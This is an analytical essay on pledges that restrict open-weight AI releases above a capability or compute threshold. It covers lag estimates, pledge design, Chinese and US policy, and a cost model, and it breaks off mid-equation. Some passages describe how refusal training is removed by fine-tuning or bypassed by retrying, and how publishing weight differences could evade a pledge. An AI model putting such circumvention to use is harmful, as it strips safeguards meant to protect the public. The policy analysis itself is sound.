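# Open-weight release pledges that bind only above a capability or compute threshold

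## Open weights, release restraint and the developers behind the frontier

The weights of an AI model, also called parameters, are the numbers that training sets and that determine how the model responds to any input. A large model has hundreds of billions of them. Muse Spark Open, which Meta released in October 2026, has 816 billion, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). Most people use such models through a website or an API, an interface through which other programs send requests, while the developer keeps the weights on its own servers. A model has open weights if its developer publishes them, so that anyone with enough hardware can download, run and modify the model.

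Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, reserves the term "open source" for releases that include the training data and code as well as the weights. Few developers release all three. None of the sixteen notable open releases in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) came with the data recipe that the standard definition of open source requires. Licences also vary. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, lets anyone use and resell its models, while its rival Moonshot requires a separate agreement from larger companies that sell access to Kimi K3. Lambert notes that courts have not yet tested most of these terms.

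The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests AI models. Its July 2026 analysis, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, lists the practical attractions of open models. An organisation can host an open model privately, so that no data goes back to a provider, and can adapt it to its own tasks. No provider can change or retire the model later. Some safety research also needs access to weights. Open models are cheaper too. One long simulated cyberattack cost about $85 with Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

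A release is also final, because once copies sit on private machines, the developer cannot withdraw the model, watch what people do with it or ban anyone. Monitoring and the classifiers that screen requests for signs of misuse run on the developer's servers, so they do not come with the download. Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, does come with it because it changes the weights. But whoever holds the weights can train them further, and AISI notes that this often reverses refusal training easily. AISI's testers got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals of cyber tasks without any further training, by trying again a few times. DeepSeek seems to recognise that server-side safeguards do not come with a published model. Under a policy that it posted on 3 December 2026, and that was gone from its site a day later, it would test models meant for publication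 without any service-level guardrails, as the Chinese news site 观察者网 reported in *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026).

How much harm open-weight releases cause is disputed. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists in *Open-weight models* an October 2026 test in which Z.ai's GLM-5.3 produced working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that were public but had not yet shipped to users. Defenders use open models too. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach, and its chief executive argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted alongside him in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, calls that overstated because hospitals cannot change tactics within a week the way a ransomware crew can.

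### What one developer's restraint is worth

When a developer withholds a model it considers too dangerous to publish, anyone, including people whom a closed service would ban, can still use the best model that other developers have published. Withholding therefore lowers publicly available capability only if the withheld model would have been the strongest one published, and then only to the level of the next strongest. If every developer but one holds back, publicly available capability is set by whatever that developer publishes. The others' restraint delays public access only until that developer releases a comparable model.

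*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) places Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open model on 3 December 2026, 93 days behind the closed leaders. Amazon's Ergo, the strongest open model from a US company, was 177 days behind. Withholding Ergo would not have changed P. If every Chinese developer had held back, P would have fallen roughly to Ergo's level, a delay of 84 days. This estimate treats capability as a single scale, which it isn't. A delay still has value. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the strongest closed systems can act before attackers get similar ones without safeguards.

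Only the developer that holds back loses ground during those days. The newsletter Interconnects describes adoption of open models as "brutally concentrated", so a company that sits out a round may lose most of its users. It also loses influence, as Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued in an August 2026 essay that presented Meta's open models as critical to challenging DeepSeek and Moonshot (Fortune, 2026). Meta had offered its Muse Spark model only through an API in April, but by October it was publishing weights again, after extra safety training and a check against its internal risk thresholds (Chen, 2026, *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*). This is a free-rider problem because everyone benefits from restraint, but only the developers that exercise it bear the losses, and one developer that releases anyway can cancel most of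 the benefit. The US government has not solved it by law. Washington debated a ban on open models in the summer of 2026 and declined it, according to Mozilla, and the White House's voluntary reviews of cyber risk reportedly left open models out.

One response is a tiered pledge, whose members commit not to publish weights above a stated threshold of training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used in training) or capability, but may publish anything below it. A developer whose best model is below the threshold gives up nothing when it signs, so companies that would refuse a general ban should find this pledge easier to accept. Each company that joins leaves one fewer uncommitted developer that could later undo the leaders' restraint. How soon the pledge restricts a developer depends on how far behind it is and how fast it is catching up.

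### Who publishes weights and who trails whom

Chinese companies publish the strongest open models. Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek all release the weights of their flagships, and Moonshot published those of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. According to Epoch AI's model data, Alibaba released the weights of Qwen3.5 in February 2026 but offered Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus only through an API. The main European publisher of open models is the French company Mistral, which released Mistral Large 4.

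In the United States, Meta and Amazon have published large models since October, and Nvidia publishes its Nemotron models along with much of their training data. OpenAI and Google keep their best models closed and publish weaker ones. OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b on 5 August 2025 and its closed flagship GPT-5 two days later. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results on many benchmarks into one number, the open model scores 141 and the closed one 150. So OpenAI was already voluntarily doing roughly what a tiered pledge would require of everyone. Anthropic offers its Claude models only as a service.

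Amazon (2026) compared most of these developers' models when it launched Ergo on 1 December. It ran many of the tests itself and had a product to sell, so small differences deserve little weight, but bias is unlikely to explain the large ones.

| Model | Developer | Weights | GDPval-AA (professional work) | DeepSWE (coding) | Terminal-Bench Science | Ultra Long Horizon (Amazon's own test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
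| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | closed | 84.4 | 75.2 | 70.2 | 72.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | closed | 90.8 | 71.3 | 61.2 | 60.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | closed | 87.5 | 71.2 | 67.9 | 44.9 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | open | 89.0 | 77.9 | 35.7 | 13.1 |
| Ergo | Amazon | open | 86.2 | 74.2 | 21.3 | 20.5 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | open | 87.4 | 69.5 | 5.7 | 9.7 |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral | open | 86.7 | 59.1 | 3.1 | 7.5 |
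| Muse Spark Open | Meta | open | 86.3 | 56.6 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Nvidia | open | 78.7 | 3.7 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

Almost all the models score about the same on professional work, and on DeepSWE Moonshot's open Kimi model beats every closed model. On the longest tasks, the best closed model scores three and a half times as high as the best open one. Among the open models, Mistral's and Meta's score well below Moonshot's on three of the four tests, and Nvidia's scores near zero on those three. The developers behind the frontier could therefore reach any given threshold at very different times.

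### How long the lag is

The lag is the time by which the best open model trails the best closed one. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the open model with the highest ECI score and found the most recent date on which the best model in existence was not significantly better. The average gap was four months. To test significance, Epoch refitted its index many times on resampled benchmark results and used a lenient threshold, counting an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the refits. When the open model's actual score had to be higher, the lag was six months. Epoch's earlier estimate, from October 2025, was three months.

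Raschka's comparison, the most recent, uses the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm. It counts back from the day a model's weights became public to the first day a publicly available closed model had scored as high, and makes no allowance for uncertainty. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out and 93 days behind on 3 December, although the model had not changed. A lag measured this way grows by a day every day until a better open model appears, so an estimate made just after a big release will look short. Measured at release, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 130 days in January 2025, Kimi K3 95 days in mid-2026 and Ergo 175 days. These figures show little trend.

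One measure suggests that the gap is closing. Mozilla fitted curves to data from METR, an organisation that measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time, and estimated that open models lag closed ones by 4.4 months. Task length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models and every 3.9 months for open ones. A 4.4-month lag therefore means that closed models handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5) ≈ 1.74 times as long, and open models would catch up in about eleven months if both rates held. However, Epoch's average lag rose from three months to four over a similar period, which is a reason to doubt that extrapolation.

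Two recent estimates compare the cyberattack skills of open and closed models. AISI gave models 70 short tasks in areas such as reverse engineering and cryptography, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. AISI also ran models through simulated networks, including a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On these networks, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. The results give a gap of four to seven months, down from the six to ten months AISI had measured for open models released between January and September 2025. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it rests on fewer tests. In the second estimate, published on 16 October 2026, Epoch AI put the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on a cyber version of the ECI. The two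 estimates used different tests, so they do not show that the gap widened again over the summer.

Even a short lag can leave a large difference in ability. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model at cyber tasks when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed US models. Two closed models from April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had made some of the largest jumps AISI has seen. AISI's figure of a four-to-seven-month lag describes open models catching up with the level closed models had reached in February, and AISI warns that it does not predict whether open models will repeat the April jumps.

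Part of the spread comes from the age of the tests. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, scored models on the benchmarks of their own era, with the best result set to 100. By December 2024 DeepSeek V3 had scored 94.1, close to the 95.5 of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had been out for seven months. On a new and hard test, the score gap can be large even when the lag is short. Kimi K3.1 Pro gets about half the closed leader's score on Terminal-Bench Science, but four times that of Claude Opus 4.8, from the previous closed generation, so it is less than a generation behind.

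The measured gap also depends on whether developers can see the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks posted on the forum LessWrong, found open models four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Epoch AI suspects that open developers tune their models harder to the public tests. Amazon's figures fit that explanation. Kimi beats Opus 5.5 by 77.9 to 71.3 on DeepSWE, a public benchmark, but loses by 58.6 to 85.3 on software tasks from Amazon's own business, which no outside developer could have trained on.

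The gap between open and closed models probably does differ between domains. Closed developers see how millions of people use their products, and Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) names training directly on that feedback as the first technical area where they could dominate. Visual reasoning may be another. Epoch AI found open models about seven months behind on a furniture assembly test.

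All these estimates count only models that outsiders can test. Leading companies sometimes keep their strongest models private for months, for safety or commercial reasons, and both Epoch and Raschka note that this could hide part of the gap. The lag behind the strongest models in existence is longer by however long those models stay private.

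## What a tiered pledge binds its members to do

A tiered pledge might read: "Until the end of 2028, we will not publish the weights of any model that scores above 150 on an agreed index, as measured by an agreed laboratory, until a year after we first sell access to it." A real pledge would also have to specify the act it restricts, the measure that triggers the restriction, the reference point for that measure, the consequence for a model above the threshold, who does the measuring, and how long the promise lasts.

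### The parts of the pledge

A tiered pledge bars its members from publishing the weights of models above the threshold. A member may still train such a model, use it in-house and sell access to it through an API. It is less clear whether "publishing" includes sharing weights with a restricted group. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report from the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, suggests letting only credentialed researchers download the riskier models, much as the UK Biobank vets the scientists who use its medical data. Such downloads still put weights on other people's machines, and a pledge that ignored them would let a member distribute weights to thousands of people under the label of a research programme. A sandbox avoids this problem because researchers can experiment on a model without ever holding its weights.

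A pledge can set its threshold on training compute or on capability. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, rank the options by accuracy and cost. Developers can work out training compute before they start, but it tracks capability only loosely. General benchmarks track it more closely, although scores are misleading when test questions have leaked into the training data. Tests for dangerous abilities, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, are the most informative and the most expensive. The pledge's core rule is that a member may freely publish a model m on date t only if c(m) ≤ θ(t), where c(m) is the model's measured value and θ(t) is the threshold on that date.

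A pledge that uses several measures also needs a rule for combining them. Toh and Jain rate each system on its capability, its autonomy, the stakes of the domain it serves, and its purpose and safety record, and then assign it the highest tier that any of the four indicates. A specialised model for biological design could therefore end up in a restricted tier even if its general ability is modest. That makes sense for safety, but it makes the pledge less attractive to developers behind the frontier, because trailing in general ability no longer guarantees that their models stay below the threshold.

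The reference point determines how θ(t) changes over time. A fixed threshold is a constant. If it were 145 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, OpenAI could have published gpt-oss-120b (141) in August 2025 but would have had to keep GPT-5 (150) closed. Epoch AI's estimates put open models four to six months behind the frontier, so the best of them probably passed GPT-5's score by early 2026, and a threshold of 145 would now restrict the companies that publish them. A relative threshold moves with other models. In its simplest form, members may match the strongest current open model but not exceed it, so θ(t) is the highest c of any open model published before t. DeepSeek's policy of December 2026 uses this kind of reference point, since it sorts new models into three levels by comparing them with existing ones.

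Pledges can be strict or mild in what they require above the threshold. The strictest forbids publication for as long as the pledge lasts. A pledge to delay release gives defenders time to prepare and the developer a date to plan around. A conditional pledge lets a member publish once it has passed some further test. One possible test is whether a model's safeguards survive adversarial fine-tuning, meaning deliberate retraining to remove them. Toh and Jain call this the test that matters for any open-weight release. Few models would pass it today. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open Meta model, for less than $200 of computing. Conditions can also be loosely drafted. If the member alone judges whether it has met them, the pledge may restrict very little.

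It matters who measures whether a model crosses the threshold. Toh and Jain describe three arrangements. Developers can classify their own models, which is quick but leaves the result unverified. Regulators can set thresholds in law, which carries authority but is slow and coarse. An independent body can certify each classification, which is the option Toh and Jain prefer.

Some evidence suggests that developers left to themselves reach incompatible judgements. In 2025 Anthropic flagged its closed Claude Opus 4 as potentially posing a high risk of helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The May 2025 update of DeepSeek's open R1 scored higher on general benchmarks, and DeepSeek published it with minimal constraints. Özcan and colleagues present this as one company withholding what another gives away. The example is weaker than it looks, because Anthropic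 does not publish weights in any case and general benchmarks do not measure weapons risk. But nobody outside the two companies could determine whether their judgements conflicted, since Anthropic had not disclosed its tests and thresholds.

How long a pledge binds its members matters because developers cannot take back published weights. A member that quits can immediately release everything it has withheld, and no later agreement will undo that. A pledge that members can leave overnight does little more than state their current intentions. A notice period would help, as would a clause that keeps models trained during membership under the pledge's terms after the member leaves. A company's own policy has no such safeguards. When DeepSeek took its policy document off its website, as 观察者网 reported, no other developer had standing to object, and the removal did not reveal whether the company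 still follows the policy internally.

### How it differs from other rules

A ban on all open releases is a pledge with the threshold set at zero. It would stop Mistral or Nvidia from publishing models that add nothing to what people can already download. It would also give up the benefits of open weights at every level of capability, whereas a tiered pledge gives them up only above the threshold.

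Signing a tiered pledge restricts nothing by itself, and a developer could belong for years before it trained a model that the pledge affects. Other commitments apply to a company as soon as it signs. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six large AI firms signed a voluntary accord with President Trump in September 2026 that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Those commitments do not apply to any other company, however strong its models.

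A rule based on country of origin, like a rule on named companies, applies regardless of a model's capability. Cheung and Wang (2026) note in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that by July the discussion in Washington had shifted towards banning open models based on their origin. Such a ban would cover a weak Chinese model but not a strong American one.

A tiered pledge is harder to separate from a rule that permits any release with adequate safeguards. Özcan and colleagues favour something close to this safeguards rule, arguing that developers should open a model only when there is credible evidence that they can mitigate its risks. The two rules differ on two kinds of model. A frontier model with excellent safeguards may be released under the safeguards rule but not under a strict tiered pledge. A weak model that has had no safety testing may be released under the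 tiered pledge, whereas the safeguards rule puts the burden of proof on its developer. The second difference probably matters more to a small company, because safety testing costs money even when the result is obvious.

For the most capable models, the difference between a safeguards rule and a flat prohibition depends on whether any safeguard can survive once other people have the weights. Özcan and colleagues describe three lines of research, all at an early stage: added layers that resist tampering, encryption of the parameters so that only authorised users can modify a model, and "unlearning", which is meant to erase dangerous knowledge from a trained model. If none of them works, the only open models that are safe to release are those too weak to do much harm, and the safeguards rule is in effect a capability threshold. If one of them does work, a flat prohibition above the threshold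 would be needlessly strict, which is the best argument for a pledge that allows release on conditions.

A rule on training restricts a developer much earlier than a rule on release. Toh and Jain pair their access tiers with a Capability Boundary, a ceiling above which nobody should build or deploy a system. Companies have begun to limit training voluntarily. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, reports that OpenAI paused some internal training to meet its safety standards, and that Anthropic moved the first stage of training for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027. Members of a tiered pledge accept no such limit. They can still train, sell and improve their models, so the promise is comparatively easy to make. However, the weights are then stored on a server, where thieves can reach them.

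### Three published schemes

Several authors have proposed sorting models into tiers, with open weights for the lowest tier and no public download for the highest. Three of these schemes are specific enough to compare, including one that Chen Bing of Nankai University in Tianjin presented in May 2026 at a roundtable convened by the intellectual property court of China's Supreme People's Court.

| | *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan and colleagues) | MAIAM (Toh and Jain) | Chen Bing's tiers (via Cheung and Wang) |
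|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom tier | Open weights, for most systems | "AI for Learning": open weights, anonymous use acceptable | Basic and general-purpose technology: open release with a regulatory filing |
| Middle tier | Downloads for credentialed researchers, or sandboxes | "AI for Exploration": open or gated, with more controls as capability rises | Strategic and frontier technology: export controls and a security assessment |
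| Top tier | No release | "Full-Scale Frontier AI": no public download, recorded access for vetted organisations | Core technology bearing on national security: in principle no open release, or a limited one under strict control |
| What sets the tier | Demonstrated safety, with no number attached | Highest tier indicated by any of four ratings | Importance to the state and to national security |
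| Who decides | Developers, using thresholds from AI safety institutes | Regulators or an independent evaluation body | Chinese authorities |
| Status | Think-tank proposal, partly voluntary | Academic proposal for regulators | Academic proposal for a state rule, not law |

None of the three proposals is a pledge. Toh and Jain's tiers explicitly govern who may obtain a capability, and they want regulators to run the system, so a developer's consent would not matter. Chen's scheme would be law if Beijing adopted it. *Beyond the Binary* comes closest, because it asks developers to adopt common standards before any law requires them to, but it calls for those standards to be enforceable eventually. It also leaves the threshold to the safety institutes, and concedes that their priorities are quite different.

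A government can impose a filing requirement on companies that dislike it, but a pledge needs signatures. Each duty in the free tier, even a form to fill in, therefore gives a trailing developer a reason to stay out. A government's rule applies only within its jurisdiction, however, so Chen's top tier would bind Moonshot and DeepSeek but not Meta or Amazon.

Of the three, Chen's tiers have the most political support, though how much is hard to judge. Cheung and Wang think Beijing is converging on tiered governance. Their evidence is a set of academic proposals, a late-July explainer from a commentary account run by the state broadcaster, and meetings at which the Ministry of Commerce discussed limits on the most advanced models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. None of this has led to legislation, and Beijing has strong reasons to go slowly. Publishing weights lets developers around the world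 improve Chinese models, which partly makes up for a shortage of advanced chips. It also gives domestic chipmakers real models to optimise for.

One Chinese proposal uses a negative list instead of tiers based on general ability. Huang Li, whose research is supported by a major state fund, would bar developers from publishing any model whose weights could help someone synthesise components of biological or chemical weapons or find vulnerabilities in computer systems. Taken literally, the clause on vulnerabilities would cover a large share of current coding models, because a model that is good at finding bugs is also good at finding exploitable ones. Setting a threshold for how much help is too much would avoid this.

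In an interview with Cheung and Wang, a senior engineer at Z.ai doubted that any of this was urgent. Most people, the engineer argued, lack the computing power to run today's largest models at a scale that would threaten China's security, and the United States, which has enough computing power, already has better models. The argument works for mass deployment but is weaker for a single attack, given how cheaply AISI ran its simulated intrusion with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

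### The American framework leaves open weights out

The US government took almost the opposite approach in August 2026. Its framework for vetting advanced AI models, based on an executive order President Trump signed in June, invites companies to submit closed models for government review before release. The framework would not apply to open-weight models, according to three people familiar with the policy cited in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). The White House also told American companies that their Chinese competitors' open models would go untested, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Hong Kong's The Standard.

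Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* reported that the White House framework contains an explicit statement that nothing in it restricts open models once developers have released them. Read narrowly, that would allow reviewing an open model before release, when a review could still make a difference. The anonymous accounts point to a full exemption. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns about threats mount* reported that the White House had still not published the document by 10 September, so outsiders cannot tell which reading is right.

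The framework sorts models by how their developers release them, whereas a tiered pledge sorts open models by capability. An earlier American rule also treated open and closed models differently. Issued in January 2025, it would have required export licences for the weights of advanced closed models but exempted published weights. The government rescinded it two days before it was due to take effect. Both approaches place fewer demands on a developer that publishes its weights, which is the reverse of what a tiered pledge is meant to achieve.

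The exemption has a practical defence. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that the framework was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen. An unnamed source familiar with the discussions told Axios that it relies on companies wanting to stay on good terms with Washington, which China does not care about. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on AI, thinks the exemption could give Chinese open-model companies a boost that the administration probably does not want. Hoefer is right that a voluntary American review would not reach Moonshot, but that does not justify exempting American publishers such as Meta and Amazon.

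### Hard cases

If a member publishes a model just below the threshold and a stranger fine-tunes it until it scores above, open weights above the threshold exist even though nobody has broken the pledge. The member released only what the pledge allowed, and the stranger never signed it. Members cannot police this kind of fine-tuning. Alibaba's Qwen models alone have more than 100,000 derivatives on Hugging Face, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, cited by Cheung and Wang. Toh and Jain conclude that evaluators learn little about a model's derivatives by testing the base model.

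That conclusion is strongest for refusals, which are easy to remove. A capability threshold should not depend on refusals, and adding real ability usually takes more work than removing a refusal. The best available fix is for the evaluator to fine-tune the model before release, give it good tools, and compare that stronger version with the threshold. A compute threshold would miss the problem. If a member trained the base model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and a fine-tune adds 1%, the total is 9.09 × 10^25, still under a threshold of 10^26, even if the fine-tune makes the model much better at writing exploits.

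Distillation trains a small model (the student) on the outputs of a larger one (the teacher), which raises the question of whether a student should be restricted because its teacher was. Toh and Jain put small and distilled models in the bottom tier, on the grounds that they deliver most of the educational value at a fraction of the risk. That is true of most, and a pledge aimed at what the public can download ought to test the student itself. Restricting students because of their teachers would block harmless models, and it would most affect companies such as Google, which keep their best models closed and publish weaker ones. But a student can acquire much of its teacher's skill with little training compute of its own, so a compute threshold would need to count some of the teacher's training or add a capability test. Non-members can also distil from a member's paid service, and a pledge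 that restricts only the publication of weights would not prevent this.

Splitting a model into parts could defeat a careless text. Weights are numbers, so a developer can subtract the weights of a free model from those of a restricted model of the same shape and publish the difference, Δ. Anyone who downloads both files recovers the restricted model by addition:

W_restricted = W_free + Δ

Neither file has to be above the threshold by itself, and Δ would probably not run as a model. The same method works with an adapter, a small file of changes that a user applies to a base model, or with several specialist models and a program that sends each question to the right one. The pledge should therefore apply to whatever a downloader can assemble from published parts, and hold the member who publishes the last missing part responsible. Responsibility would still be unclear when two members independently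 publish components that a third party combines in a way neither expected.

A member whose weights are stolen has not broken a promise about publishing. But excusing every leak would be a mistake, because outsiders cannot easily tell a deliberate leak from a careless one. A pledge could therefore require members to protect restricted weights to a stated standard, and count a leak that results from falling short of it as a breach. States have stronger tools than a pledge does. At the Ministry of Commerce meetings, for example, Chinese officials raised the idea of treating the leak or theft of AI technology as an offence under the National Security Law.

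Under a relative threshold, a leak can also raise the limit on what members may publish. If the leaked model counts as the strongest open model, every member may publish models up to its level, including the one whose model leaked. Ignoring a model that anyone can download would be artificial, since withholding an equally capable one no longer protects anybody. A reasonable compromise is to count a leaked model once copies are clearly widespread, except when setting the threshold for the developer it came from.

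In the last case, a member wants to publish a model it trained a year ago, which was well above the threshold at the time. A fixed threshold would still prohibit this, because neither the model's training compute nor the threshold has changed. A relative threshold would probably allow it. If open models lag by four months, they would have caught up with that model about eight months ago, so publishing it would add little. But a relative threshold rises only while someone keeps publishing models above it. If every capable developer had joined and kept to the pledge, the threshold would not move, and the member still couldn't publish the year-old model unless the pledge also set an expiry date.

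Better tools can lift a model that was below the threshold on release day above it a year later. Özcan and colleagues say that their standards would not require developers to withdraw existing models. A pledge covering open weights could not realistically require this, because developers cannot recall copies that others have downloaded.

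## Who pays to join, and how the free tier changes the price

One developer outside a pledge can undo the restraint of everyone who signed it, so the pledge's supporters have to explain why nearly every company that matters would sign.

1. Restraint fails if any one capable developer publishes, because everybody can then download a comparable model.
2. Only a developer able to train a model above the threshold can defect in a way that matters.
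3. A developer whose best model is below the threshold gives up nothing by signing today.
4. So only a few companies have to make a sacrifice now, and the others can join cheaply before they become able to undo it.

The claim that only capable developers matter holds only if models below the threshold do little harm, which depends on where the threshold is set. The weakest step is the conclusion that joining requires little sacrifice from companies below the threshold. Such a company gives up nothing today by signing, but it gives up releases it hopes to make in later years, when its models are better.

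### The cost of a signature

For developer i, the expected cost of signing is

C_i = Σ_t d^t × p_i(t) × v_i(t)

The variable t counts years from now, and d is the discount factor, the fraction of its value that a benefit keeps if it arrives a year later. The chance that developer i's best model is above the threshold in year t is p_i(t). The term v_i(t) is how much more the developer gains from releasing that model openly than from the most profitable option the pledge still allows, such as selling access through an API. Under a full ban, p is 1 for every developer in every year. Anthropic never publishes weights, so its v is zero and it would lose nothing by signing, however strong its models became.

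Suppose five developers have models with the scores below, and each would earn the profit shown, in arbitrary units, from an open release this year.

| Developer | Score | Value of an open release | Cost of a full ban | Cost of a threshold at 85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 92 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| C | 90 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| D | 75 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| E | 60 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Total | | 41 | 41 | 30 |

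A full ban costs 41 this year. The threshold costs 30, only about a quarter less, and A, B and C pay all of it. The threshold therefore mostly changes who pays, and it reduces the number of companies with a reason to refuse from five to three.

Suppose D has a 60% chance of passing 85 next year, and the discount factor is 0.9. Under the tiered pledge, its expected loss for that year is 0.9 × 0.6 × 6 = 3.24. Under a ban, D would lose 6 this year and 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 next year, so its expected two-year loss under the pledge is 28% of its loss under the ban. The proportional saving shrinks as the pledge gets longer. If D's chance rises to 80% in the following year and 90% in the year after that, its expected loss over all four years is 11.06 under the pledge, or 54% of the 20.63 it would lose under the ban.

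The figure of 3.24 is probably too low even for next year. If D passes 85, it will be stronger than it is now, and an open release might be worth about as much to it as C's is today. With a value of 8, D's expected cost is 4.32. The leaders' 30 is probably too high, because A, B and C may still publish a model that scores 85. If such a release kept half the value of publishing their best model, they would lose 15.

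D also gains from the leaders' restraint. Its model is 25 points behind the best open model today. If the leaders published nothing above 85, the gap would shrink to 10 points and more people would use D's model. D gets that benefit whether or not it signs, so the benefit is a reason to sign only if the pledge will not take effect without D.

### What an open release is worth to a developer behind the frontier

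Outsiders cannot observe v directly, but companies have been fairly open about why they publish weights. Z.ai kept its flagship closed in 2024. Its director of product, Li Zixuan, said in an interview quoted by Cheung and Wang that DeepSeek's R1 changed the leadership's minds by showing that a company could become famous through an open model and still earn money from its API. He said you have to "expand the cake first" before taking a bite. He added that American customers do not accept an API from a Chinese company, so Z.ai has to publish weights to enter that market at all. According to the newsletter aiproem, the company also explained that Alibaba and ByteDance have cloud businesses and Z.ai does not, so its model has to be the selling point.

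For a young company, an open release also works as advertising. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, finds that widely downloaded models help new entrants hire, raise capital and win customers. Its main example is MiniMax, whose shares doubled on their first day of trading in Hong Kong in January 2026. MiniMax also had popular video generators, so openness can explain only part of its success.

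Companies that release open models mostly earn money from them indirectly. According to Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond DeepSeek*, Alibaba uses its Qwen models to bring customers to its cloud, while DeepSeek has reportedly installed models on the premises of Chinese public bodies. At least 72 local government agencies had integrated DeepSeek's models by March 2025. Meinhardt and colleagues doubt that anyone yet knows how much money these strategies will make. They also report that competitive pressure led Baidu to release its Ernie 4.5 models openly in June 2025, although its chief executive had been one of China's most vocal advocates of closed models.

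Baidu's reversal suggests that part of v exists only while rivals are publishing. A company that stops publishing alone loses users to rivals that continue, but it loses fewer if its main rivals stop at the same time. A company that estimates its loss from joining a pledge by assuming it would stop alone will therefore overestimate that loss, provided its rivals also sign.

Alibaba seems nearly indifferent about whether to release the weights of its strongest models. Chinese media reported a dispute there in January 2026 between technical staff who wanted to release everything and managers who cared more about API revenue. Willison (2026), a software developer who logs new models as they appear, records that Alibaba withheld the weights of Qwen 3.7 Max in May, then released those of the 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen 3.8 Max in July. The analyst Ben Thompson suspects that a speech by Xi Jinping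 praising open source influenced the change. If the choice is that close, the pledge would cost Alibaba little commercially, and the Chinese government's wishes might determine whether it joins.

Mistral's interest is easier to see. It earns money from an API and from installing models on customers' own machines, which appeals to European companies and public bodies that do not want to depend on American suppliers. Open weights make that offer credible. Even so, Mistral kept Mistral Medium 3 closed in May 2025, then released the weights of the larger Mistral Large 3 that December.

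How much a pledge would restrict Mistral depends heavily on the measure. In the December 2025 rankings that Meinhardt and colleagues reproduce, Mistral Large 3 scored 1429 in a comparison based on users' votes, against 1442 for the best open models. On the Artificial Analysis index, it scored 40, against 66 for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. Mistral would have been at the threshold by the first measure and well within the free tier by the second.

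The Chinese government also has its own reasons for wanting open models. Luong reports that authorities in Beijing, Guangdong and Hangzhou have invested millions in open-source AI. Meinhardt and colleagues found that most state support comes through a favourable environment, with few direct subsidies for open developers, and that DeepSeek succeeded with little or no direct help. They add that a serious accident could quickly end the support. Diplomacy is a further motive. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, 29 countries became founding members of a new World AI Cooperation Organization, and Cheung and Wang describe access to models as the main thing it provides. A Chinese company that stopped publishing its models might lose political standing as well as customers.

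Much of this would remain under a threshold. Chipmakers can tune their hardware to a model somewhat below the frontier, and a ministry in a country with few data centres may prefer a smaller model anyway. Chinese banks and armed forces need the weights to run models offline on classified data, but the developer can share those privately.

Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, put some of these motives into a game between a company that builds a general model and a specialist that adapts it. A simplified version fits in a few lines. Let a be the model's performance, s the builder's share of revenue from a closed model, r the reputational return on an open one, and c the cost of running the model, with s, r and c measured per unit of performance. If the builder opens the model fully, the specialist improves it by (1 − c)/2.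 The builder earns r × [a + (1 − c)/2] and pays a to document the model and manage its risks. If the builder keeps the model almost entirely closed, the specialist can barely improve it, and the builder earns (s − c) × a. The advantage of opening is the difference:

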